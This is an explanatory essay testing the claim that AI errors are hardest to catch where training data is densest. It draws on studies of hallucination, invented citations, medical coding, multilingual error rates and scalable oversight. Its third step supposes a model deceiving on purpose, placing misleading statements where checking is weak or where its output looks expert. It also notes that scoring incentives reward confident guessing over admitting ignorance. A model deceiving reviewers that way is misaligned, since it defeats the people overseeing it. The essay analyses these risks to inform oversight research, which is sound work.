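# Is AI output hardest to tell from expert work where training data is densest?

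## The argument and the terms it turns on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a large body of writing, much of it from the internet. That writing covers some subjects in depth and barely touches others, and the difference shows in the model's answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The model answered questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined to answer about "Michael Batkin", a name it had no information on. Researchers found that the model declines by default, and that an internal signal marking familiar names switches this default off. The signal sometimes misfires when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, and the model then invents an answer. When the researchers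 switched the signal on by hand for Batkin, the model stated quite consistently that he plays chess.

There is a similar contrast in medicine. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) tested four Chinese models from around early 2025 on 56 clinical cases. Half the patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a very common lung condition, and half had relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease. Accuracy on the common disease stayed between 82% and 93% at every diagnostic stage. On the rare disease, two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao 1.5, started at 32% and 36% and reached 71% and 79% only after receiving further test results.

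Scarcity of text may not be the whole cause. Relapsing polychondritis is also difficult because it affects several organ systems at once, which is partly why Wang and colleagues chose it. Isolating the cause is also hard more generally. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, treats how common a disease is, how famous it is and how often it appears in training text as too closely tied for the data to separate cleanly.

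These comparisons measure how often a model is right. The worry here is about the mistakes it still makes on well-covered subjects, such as Jordan and the common lung diseases. If nearly everything a model writes on a subject looks like a specialist's work, a reader may have little chance of noticing a false sentence.

### How a model learns, and why it makes things up

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. This process repeats over a vast quantity of text. The model can state that Jordan played basketball because many documents made "basketball" a probable word near his name, not because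 anyone entered that fact individually.

Such documents are very unevenly spread. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the spread as roughly a power law, in which a small fraction of facts occurs very often and most facts occur rarely. The rare ones make up the long tail, which includes facts about small languages, local customs, specialist procedures and poorly digitised history. On average, a fact's effect on the model's internal numbers during training is proportional to how often the fact occurs. A rare fact has a weak, irregular effect, which later text can overwrite. For such a fact, the model can often score better on its training objective by predicting something generic and likely than by predicting the specific truth. Data density here means how much text on a subject, person, language or kind of work a model was trained on.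 Researchers usually have to estimate it from a proxy such as document counts or page views.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

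Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any text generator can be used as a classifier for this task by counting as valid every statement to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that, under conditions pretraining tends to satisfy, the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges statements. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which lets them learn to tell correct spelling from incorrect. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model has no basis for telling the true date from the other 364. A well-fitted model will therefore produce false birthdays even if every sentence in its training text was true.

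Post-training turns this raw predictor into an assistant. Developers adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, and using automatic rewards where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code. Some of this work reduces hallucination, but some of the incentives encourage it. Most standard tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher however small p is. A reward built from human preferences is also an imperfect stand-in for truth and, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), can favour answers that merely sound plausible.

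On obscure subjects, post-training can reward a confident guess, but it can also, as Badhe and colleagues note, push a model to hedge or decline to avoid the penalty for being wrong. Claude's response to the name Batkin is an example of declining. The difference matters for oversight because readers get a warning from a refusal or an explicit hedge but not from a fluent invention. Fluency here means how well-formed, confident and professional an output looks, whether or not it is right.

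### What oversight has to do

Ordinary review may be enough while the reviewer has more knowledge than the model. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep working when the reviewer has less. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. They borrow an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a language model has learned from more medical research than any single clinician has, but also from a lot of dated, debunked and uninformed writing about health. A group of people with no medical training must try to get the model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay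 consistent, although a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people struggle to supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents work too quickly to follow or take on tasks their supervisors do not understand well. Proposed remedies include debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. It therefore still matters a good deal how well people and simpler automatic checks catch errors.

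### The density argument and its rivals

The density argument holds that these checks fail most where a model has seen the most text. It has four steps:

1. The more text on a subject a model saw in training, the more its output on that subject resembles expert work.
2. The more an output resembles expert work, the harder it is to find the errors that remain in it.
3. The same is true of deliberate deception: a statement that a model produces in order to mislead is harder to find when everything around it looks expert.
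4. Oversight is therefore weakest in data-rich fields, where it seems least needed.

The first step is well supported, at least for factual questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) matched questions to the training documents that mention the same people and things, and found that accuracy rose with the number of those documents. But this is evidence about accuracy, and step 2 is about how an output looks to someone checking it. A model could become more accurate on a subject without its prose changing.

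*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating step 2 directly. Barack Obama's name often occurs near the word "Chicago" because he lived and worked there. That strong association helps a model make true statements about him, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. In an unassociated one, such as saying that an unknown "Brenda Johnston" was born in Portland, the model has learned little to base an answer on. Associated errors fell mainly on popular subjects, and automatic detectors had trouble telling them from correct answers. That supports step 2 for associated errors checked by automatic detectors, but a human reader who knows where Obama was born could still catch the mistake.

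Step 3 needs separate support. A model makes honest mistakes where it lacks information or follows a false association. A model that aimed to deceive could choose where to do so, and it would have reason to prefer areas where checking is poor, whether or not training text is plentiful there.

There are two rival answers to the whole argument. One is that undetected errors gather where data is sparse. A model learns to write from all of its training text, so its prose can stay fluent on a subject it has learned almost nothing about, even as its accuracy falls. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested an extreme version of this. They combined fragments of real terms into plausible inventions such as "entermolecule chemistry", discarded any that occurred in a corpus of more than two trillion tokens (words or word fragments), and asked 21 models about the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro,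 a 2025 model, treated an invented term as real in about 3% of cases when asked whether it existed, but supplied a meaning 35% of the time when asked what it meant.

Invented concepts have no training data, so they are the zero-density case. Results for them also appear to be informative about rare concepts. Across models and question types, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare real concepts and at 0.32 with the rate for common ones (a correlation of 1 would mean the two rates move in perfect step). Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots with web search often decline correctly, presumably because the search finds nothing. Search helps less when a rare term returns a few pages, and it can't help in a hospital or security setting where the model cannot go online.

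The other rival view is that checkability matters more than the density of training data. Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can test an answer without trusting its author. Training data includes a great deal of both software and history, but code is easier to check because a programmer can run it.

### Three senses of "hard to distinguish from expert work"

"Hard to tell from expert work" can refer to authorship, quality or correctness, and people often use evidence about one as evidence about another. In the authorship sense, a reader cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In the quality sense, the output is as complete, well judged and useful as an expert's. In the correctness sense, a reader cannot tell a sound output from a flawed one, and oversight depends on being able to do so.

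The three do not always go together. A teacher may spot at once from an essay's rhythm and stock phrases that a chatbot wrote it, yet overlook a false date in it. A summary of a medical trial can contain no false statements and still fall well short of an expert's because it omits the side effect a specialist would have put first.

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. Every title and every year was wrong. Whoever typed the question knew that a machine was answering, but that knowledge did not help expose the error, because a computer scientist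 could plausibly have written a dissertation with any of these titles. Comparing the three answers does reveal a problem, since at most one can be right, but most users see only one. Few documents mention the title of one man's dissertation, so the case fits the sparse-data rival better than the density argument.

### Counting the errors that get through

Step 4 of the argument contains an ambiguity. Oversight might be "weakest" where the largest share of errors slips past the checker, or where the most errors slip past. These can be different fields, and some simple bookkeeping shows why. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that a given check fails to flag. Multiplied together they give the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass:

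undetected error rate = error rate × miss rate

In an invented example, a model working in a dense field is wrong 5% of the time, and reviewers miss 80% of its errors because the work looks good. In a sparse field, it is wrong 40% of the time, and reviewers miss 30% of its errors. Out of 1,000 outputs in the dense field, 50 are wrong and reviewers miss 40 of them, or 4% of all outputs. Out of 1,000 in the sparse field, 400 are wrong and reviewers miss 120, or 12%. Steps 1 and 2 of the density argument both hold here, but reviewers still miss three times as many errors per output in the sparse field.

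The dense field comes out worse only if its error rate times its miss rate exceeds the same product for the sparse field. Rearranged, the condition is:

(dense miss rate ÷ sparse miss rate) > (sparse error rate ÷ dense error rate)

With the invented figures, the right-hand side is 40 ÷ 5 = 8, and the left-hand side is 80 ÷ 30, about 2.7. If reviewers still missed 80% of the dense field's errors, they would have to miss fewer than 10% of the sparse field's errors for the dense field to be worse. Reviewers can miss at most 100% of the dense field's errors, so with these error rates the dense field cannot be worse once the sparse field's miss rate reaches 12.5%.

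Real ratios can be much smaller than eight to one. Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, to complete short factual statements, and sorted the subjects by Wikipedia page views. The model was wrong on 48% of the statements in the most popular group and 95% of those in the least popular. At those rates, the ranking would reverse if a checker missed errors on famous subjects a little more than twice as often as errors on obscure ones. The ranking therefore depends on how fast errors become rarer as data grows, compared with how fast the remaining ones become harder to see.

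Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs a slightly different figure, the chance that an output is wrong given that it passed review. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example never reject a correct answer. Then in the dense field, 990 outputs pass and 40 of them are wrong, about 4%. In the sparse field, 720 pass and 120 are wrong, about 17%.

The number of questions matters too. If people put 100,000 questions to the model in the dense field and 10,000 in the sparse one, the same rates leave 4,000 undetected errors in the first and 1,200 in the second, so the dense field produces more undetected errors in total even though each answer is less likely to contain one. Cheang and colleagues point out that if popular subjects make up much of what people ask about, associated errors could be a substantial part of the hallucinations users meet. Errors also differ in how much harm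 they do, and one missed mistake in a drug dose can do more harm than a thousand in film trivia.

Many studies of automatic detectors report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of an error rate or a miss rate. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector gives two false answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true answers 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each false answer with each true one gives four pairs, and the false answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When Cheang and colleagues used the probability that LLaMA-3-8B assigned to its own answer as a detector, the AUROC was 0.86 for unassociated hallucinations but 0.49, no better than guessing, for associated ones.

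An AUROC cannot be used directly in the formula above because it measures how well a detector ranks cases across all possible cut-offs, while a miss rate depends on the chosen cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers the miss rate but also flags more correct answers, so reviewers spend more time checking. AUROC also does not reflect how common errors are, so two fields can have the same AUROC but very different numbers of missed errors.

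## Whether errors become rarer as training data grow

It is hard to measure how steeply errors fall as training data grow, because few developers publish the text they train their models on, and estimates based on different proxies for that text have been quite different.

### What researchers count

Data density can describe a single fact as well as a whole subject or language. For a fact, it is the number of times the training text states that fact, in any wording. The web has a huge amount of text about Barack Obama, but the name of one of his primary-school teachers may appear in only a few documents. A model's training data can therefore be dense on a subject but sparse on the fact a user asks about.

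Researchers use several proxies, and each leaves something out:

| Proxy | What researchers count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents naming a person or thing | Training documents in which software recognises the name | Whether the document states the fact in question |
| Wikipedia page views | Visits to an article | How much text exists elsewhere |
| Word-sequence counts | Exact matches of a phrase in the training text | Other wordings of the same fact |
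| A paper's citations | Later papers that list it | Whether those papers repeat its findings |
| A language's digital footprint | Its share of web text, or its number of Wikipedia articles | Which subjects that text covers |
| Self-rated familiarity | The model's own report of what it knows | Mistakes in that report |

Word-sequence counts are weak predictors of error, though they look the most direct. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, used the RedPajama models because the full training text, 1.3 trillion tokens, is public. One of their example questions gives the publication date of the Communist Manifesto, 21 February 1848, and asks which two people wrote it. The word "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times in the training text and the fragment "21, 1848" about 4,600 times, but neither count shows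 how many documents say that Marx and Engels wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues used the average count for a question's wording to predict whether the answer would be right. On general-knowledge questions, the AUROC was about 0.6, a little better than guessing. Answers whose wording had very high counts were often false, perhaps because they were stock phrases. The counts helped somewhat when the researchers combined them with the probability the model gave its own answer. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 64% to 73% on one set of questions, which had equal numbers of true and false answers, but barely changed on another.

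A more basic problem with self-rated familiarity is that models can report familiarity with things that have no training data at all. Jung and Gonen asked models directly whether invented festivals, elections and other named things existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 29% of them as real, and Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, treated 48% as real.

All of the text-based counts also miss what a model gains after pretraining. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) labelled 800 exchanges from 2023 chat logs. They found false, inconsistent or off-target answers in 31% of all exchanges and in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers, even though text on that subject is plentiful. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that by 2026 leading models had contributed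 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Post-training on automatically checked answers probably explains part of that improvement, but a count of mathematics documents would not include it. These counts also leave out web search, which can supply facts missing from the training text.

### The floor that one-off facts set

In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a certain kind of model must hallucinate at or above a minimum rate, which can be calculated from a simple count of the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues restate the proof for a simplified setting in which each training document makes one statement. A monofact is a statement that appears exactly once, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents.

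This rate estimates how much the training text leaves out. Suppose that each of 1,000 documents states one fact, and that 200 of those facts appear in no other document. A document picked at random then has a 20% chance of stating a fact that the other 999 do not, so the next document to arrive has roughly the same chance of stating a new one. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

The proof applies to calibrated models. Roughly, if statements are grouped by the probability such a model assigns them, the average probability in each group matches how often those statements occur in real text. About 20% of new text consists of facts absent from the training data, so a calibrated model must assign about 20% of its probability to statements absent from that data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so almost all of that 20% goes to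 falsehoods. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents stated one-off facts, the minimum error rate would be about 1%.

The full result subtracts some terms from this floor:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − calibration error − sparsity term − sampling term

The sparsity term becomes negligible when false statements greatly outnumber true ones. The sampling term is √(6 ln(6/δ) ÷ N), where N is the number of documents and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ at 5% and 1,000 documents, it is 0.17, so a perfectly calibrated model would have a guaranteed floor of only about 3% in the first case and none in the second. With a million documents and the same monofact rates, the term shrinks to 0.005, and the floors are about 19.5% and 0.5%.

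Besides one-statement documents, the proof requires the strong assumptions that the training text contains no falsehoods, that false statements are exponentially more numerous than true ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The last assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or the year *The Shining* came out, but not for systematic ones. A model that has learned how decimals work can correctly identify 2.345754 as smaller than 8.754 even if the two numbers never appeared together in its training text.

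Uzunoglu and colleagues relaxed that assumption to study scientific discovery, where existing data make some unseen statements more plausible than others. They trained models on collections with different monofact rates and tested them on results in materials science and genomics that came after the models' training. Models trained on more one-off facts made more correct discoveries. In subjects with enough structure, then, some of the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to true ones, although a model that makes such guesses will get some wrong.

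The floor also doesn't apply to a model that isn't calibrated. A model that only repeated its training statements would never hallucinate in this setting, but it would be badly calibrated because it would assign no probability to new facts. Post-training that teaches a model to decline unfamiliar questions may work partly by making it less calibrated. The theorem also describes unprompted output, so someone who asks mostly about one-off facts could see a far higher error rate than the floor.

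The theorem's most important feature for the density argument is that the floor depends on repetition, not volume. Adding 9,000 documents that each state a different new fact to the collection with 10 one-off facts in 1,000 documents would make it ten times larger but raise its monofact rate from 1% to 90%. A busy research field may be similar, since much of the text it produces reports findings that few other documents repeat. More text on a subject should reduce errors on its well-known facts, but it may also add many facts that the model learns poorly.

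### Rare concepts

Tests on individual facts mostly agree with the theory. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that accuracy rises with the number of relevant training documents, and Zhang and colleagues describe this relationship as causal. Jung and Gonen cite the same study and a 2023 paper by Mallen and colleagues as evidence that models hallucinate disproportionately on long-tail facts.

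Jung and Gonen classified concepts as rare or common by counting exact matches in Dolma, a public collection of training text. A rare concept had at most 15 matches and a common one at least 500. They found that models declined to answer about rare and invented concepts at similar rates, but this does not give an error rate for rare concepts. Declining also did not always prevent errors. Of the 64 responses they read in which a model declined, 17% still contained a false claim about a related concept.

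Their tests of specialised models gave mixed results. SaulLM-7B, a version of Mistral 7B with extra training on legal text, supplied information about invented legal terms in 90% of cases, against 64% for the original model. BioMistral, which had extra biomedical training, also did worse than the original on invented medical terms (76% against 67%), while Google's MedGemma did much better than its general-purpose counterpart (47% against 90%). Extra text on a subject may teach a model how the subject's terms usually sound without teaching it which terms exist. The results suggest that how developers carry out the extra training matters at least as much as the amount of text.

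### Invented references

Academic references are a convenient test because a researcher can look up the correct title, authors and year, and a paper's citation count roughly indicates how often its details appear in other documents. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 this way on computer science papers. Accuracy correlated strongly with citation count, and beyond about 1,000 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. The required output format did not allow "I don't know" as an answer, which probably increased the number of invented papers. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), found that different details of a reference become reliable at different citation counts, so a reference can be partly right.

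Web search narrows the gap between famous and obscure papers but does not close it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names of 931 papers and asked for full reference entries, with search switched on. The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Most errors were omissions, which a reader can at least see, and only 1.8% of all details were invented outright.

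Two other results from the same work show that training data cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini's accuracy was only 10 percentage points lower on recent papers than on highly cited ones, while Claude's was 39 points lower, so the quality of a model's search matters a good deal. GPT-5 also did much worse on artificial intelligence papers from 2026 than on those from 2025, although its stated knowledge cutoff was before both years. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to search engines not yet having indexed the newest papers.

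Other studies compare whole fields or topics. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and checked them against three scholarly databases. The share of references with no confirmed match was 26.6% in artificial intelligence and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser also reports an earlier study by Linardon and colleagues, in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% of those on less widely known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

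The matching rule inflates Naser's hallucination rates. More than half of the references he classed as hallucinated were close matches to real papers, and about 95% of a sample of these were genuine. Under a looser rule, the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 29% to 14%. The ranking of the fields may still be right, but he inferred how much training text each field has from its publishing habits rather than measuring it.

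In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found an even wider spread when they asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Averaged across models, the share of invalid references ranged from 28.8% in computation and language to 80.2% in digital libraries. The share also rose with the publication date the model gave, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Older papers have had more time to accumulate citations, and the newest ones may have been published after a model was trained.

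Field averages can mislead, though. Grok 4 gave only invalid references in artificial intelligence, a field that surely has plenty of training text. Xu and colleagues traced this to the model stitching together the example papers in the prompt. Medicine had the lowest overall accuracy of any field that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, even though its highly cited papers had the most citations, with a median of 3,567. They attribute this to details such as volume and issue numbers, which vary between medical databases.

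Who chooses the subject also matters. In Naser's tests, the models could choose which papers to cite, and the real papers they chose had been cited unusually often. Their median citation count ranged from 359 to about 1,130 depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. The two models with the lowest error rates had the highest medians. A model that can choose its own examples may avoid many errors by staying with well-known material, but it can't do this when a user needs a reference on a narrow point.

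### Medical codes and award-winning papers

Some studies find almost no relationship between frequency and error. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to give each medical concept in a set of hospital discharge summaries its code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. Even when the researchers marked the exact phrases that needed codes, between 14% and 19% of the models' codes were hallucinated, meaning that they did not exist in the current US edition.

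The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it was −0.04, so frequency can account for about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the particular wording made no detectable difference. The phrases that most often led to invented codes included MCV and RDW, abbreviations for measurements in a routine blood count.

The likely explanation is that the concept is common but the fact the model needs is rare. Born and colleagues estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, which show how often clinicians mention a concept but not how often it appears next to its SNOMED code in the training text. Because the code is an arbitrary number, a model can learn the pairing only if it appears repeatedly. If so, the result is compatible with the monofact theorem, but it counts against the idea that a model is reliable on any subject that is common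 in its training data.

The correlation with specificity was slightly stronger, at 0.09, with the models inventing codes more often for narrow concepts than for broad ones. Born and colleagues suggest that broad codes appear more often in training text. When the models could choose from five candidates returned by a search, they invented almost no codes. Around four in five of the codes they chose still failed to match the reference labels, some of which came from the company's own software. A measure that counts only nonexistent codes therefore misses many errors in which the code is real but wrong.

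Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, also found no significant link between citation counts and hallucinated answers in any of the nine languages they tested. They wrote 900 questions about language technology papers, 100 in each language, and had 16 openly available models answer them. Hallucination was more clearly associated with the type of question, at 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

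The two studies asked for different things, which may explain why Sinha and colleagues did not find the strong correlation reported in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*. A paper that cites another usually prints its title and authors, so a high citation count means that the training text repeats those details many times. Sinha and colleagues asked about the content of papers, such as which Indian languages a test set covered, and hundreds of papers could cite the work without mentioning that. Their 293 papers had all won awards, so the comparison was mostly between well-known papers and very well-known ones. A relationship that holds across the whole literature could easily disappear within such a narrow range.

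### Errors across languages

Languages differ greatly in how much text they have online, so comparing them is a natural way to test whether errors become rarer as training data grow. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 11 small open models more than 51,000 questions in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles in each language. A separate model then marked any words in each answer that the article did not support.

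That detector makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected its output for precision (the share of flagged words that are errors) and recall (the share of all errors that it flags). If the detector flags 100 words in 1,000, with 60% precision and 50% recall, the corrected estimate is 100 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 120 words, or 12%.

The resulting rates did not correlate with a language's share of web text or the size of its Wikipedia. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. The models wrote longer answers in languages with more data, so those answers contained more errors in total. A reader who checks whole answers could therefore find more errors in a better-resourced language even when the rate per word is the same.

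Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing five models in four languages. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced at least one hallucination in 3% of its English answers, 6% of its German, 8% of its Danish and 19% of its Icelandic answers. For the smallest model, the rate was 7% in English and 60% in Icelandic.

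Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Thoresen and Smart gave the model a passage and asked a question whose answer appeared in it, so an error meant departing from the passage. That mainly tests how well the model reads and writes the language. Ul Islam and colleagues withheld the article and tested what the model could recall. Their questions also came from a different set of articles in each language, and the longer articles in a small Wikipedia may well cover unusually familiar subjects. They did not measure how much of the relevant information an answer included, so a model could lower its error rate in a weak language by giving few specifics.

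Neither detector is fully reliable where data are scarce. Ul Islam and colleagues had human labels for only five languages, all well resourced. For the others, they estimated the detector's accuracy using errors that GPT-4 had inserted deliberately. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detector may raise more false alarms in languages with less data. Models also tend to split words in those languages into more pieces, which gives a detector more chances to flag something.

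Sinha and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if it is both false and fluent. In Gujarati and Telugu, the models' main problem was fluency, so many bad answers fell outside this definition. A low hallucination rate in a language with little training data can therefore mean that the model's errors come in visibly broken sentences.

### How large the difference is

Where studies do find that errors are more common with sparser data, the difference is usually between twofold and sixfold:

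| Comparison | Error rate with denser data | Error rate with sparser data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and structural engineering references (Naser) | 26.6% | 50.1% | 1.9 |
| Highly cited and little-cited papers, with search (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 7.3% | 18.0% | 2.5 |
| Best and worst of 40 computing fields (Xu and colleagues) | 28.8% | 80.2% | 2.8 |
| References on depression and on less known disorders (Linardon and colleagues) | 6% | 28–29% | about 4.8 |
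| English and Icelandic answers, largest model (Thoresen and Smart) | 3% | 19% | about 6 |

The figure for the 40 computing fields overstates the typical difference because it compares the two extremes. Neither that figure nor Naser's uses a direct measure of training data. The comparison of highly cited and little-cited papers is probably the most informative of the five, because it measures citations for each paper and uses models with search.

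At its ratio of 2.5, answers about highly cited papers would contain more undetected errors on average only if a check missed those errors more than 2.5 times as often as errors about little-cited papers. This is impossible once the check misses 40% of the errors about little-cited papers. The limit is 53% at a ratio of 1.9 and about 16% at a ratio of six. In the medical coding and 30-language studies, error rates hardly vary with the proxy for density, so even a small rise in the miss rate would leave more undetected errors in the denser material.

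## Whether output in data-rich fields is harder to tell from expert work

Reviewers could miss a larger share of errors in data-rich fields if AI output there looked more like a specialist's work. Step 1 of the density argument assumes this resemblance, but the hallucination studies measured only accuracy. Some researchers test for it by asking professionals to compare the quality of AI output with that of human work, and others have people or programs classify text as human or AI writing.

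### Professional work in 44 occupations

The broadest comparison of quality is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and each task came with a human-made product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

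The main test used 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Other experts from the same occupation read the request and any attached files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time. GPT-4o, from 2024, won 12.5% of the time. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores understate what current models can do, but the differences between kinds of work may still be informative.

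A model can score near 50% even when graders can tell its work from the expert's, for example if its work is obviously better on half the tasks and obviously worse on the other half. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so they were often responding to real differences. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts review a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and the most common verdict was that its work was usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the expert preferred the model's work.

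The strongest models came close to matching the experts on government, retail and wholesale tasks, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. Win rates varied similarly between occupations, but each occupation had only five tasks, so a single unusual task can move its score by up to 20 percentage points. Models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

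Win rates on plain text were low overall, which doesn't fit the density argument well, because language models learn mostly from text and should therefore do best in that format. GPT-5 had the highest win rate on plain text, and Claude had the highest on every other file type. These results are hard to compare across file types, though, because the occupations that produce plain text are different from those that produce slides and spreadsheets. Appearance also affected the grades. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, and a prompt that mainly told GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by five points without adding any knowledge of the occupations.

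GDPval cannot settle whether step 1 is true, mainly because nobody has measured how much training text covers each occupation. An occupation may also be too broad a unit to measure. An accountant's task might depend on tax rules explained in thousands of documents and on figures found only in an attached file. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, because it had trouble inferring the missing context. General text about an occupation would probably not have supplied that context. When Claude, Gemini and Grok lost, the most common reason was that they had not fully followed the instructions, which may have nothing to do with their knowledge of the field.

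The graders may also have guessed which products came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a chatbot's style could have marked the work up or down for that reason.

### Imitating 50 authors

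A better test would change a model's training data and compare its output before and after. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon came close to this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They asked graduates of leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

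The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate version for each. Two groups of readers, 28 of the trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers, compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They chose the better written passage and the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own passages.

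| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage 58% of the time, the odds are 58/42 (about 1.38) for the AI passage and 42/58 (about 0.72) for the human one, which gives a ratio of about 1.9. The ratios look more dramatic than the percentages. In percentage terms, trained readers went from choosing the AI passage for quality about a quarter of the time to choosing it somewhat more than half the time.

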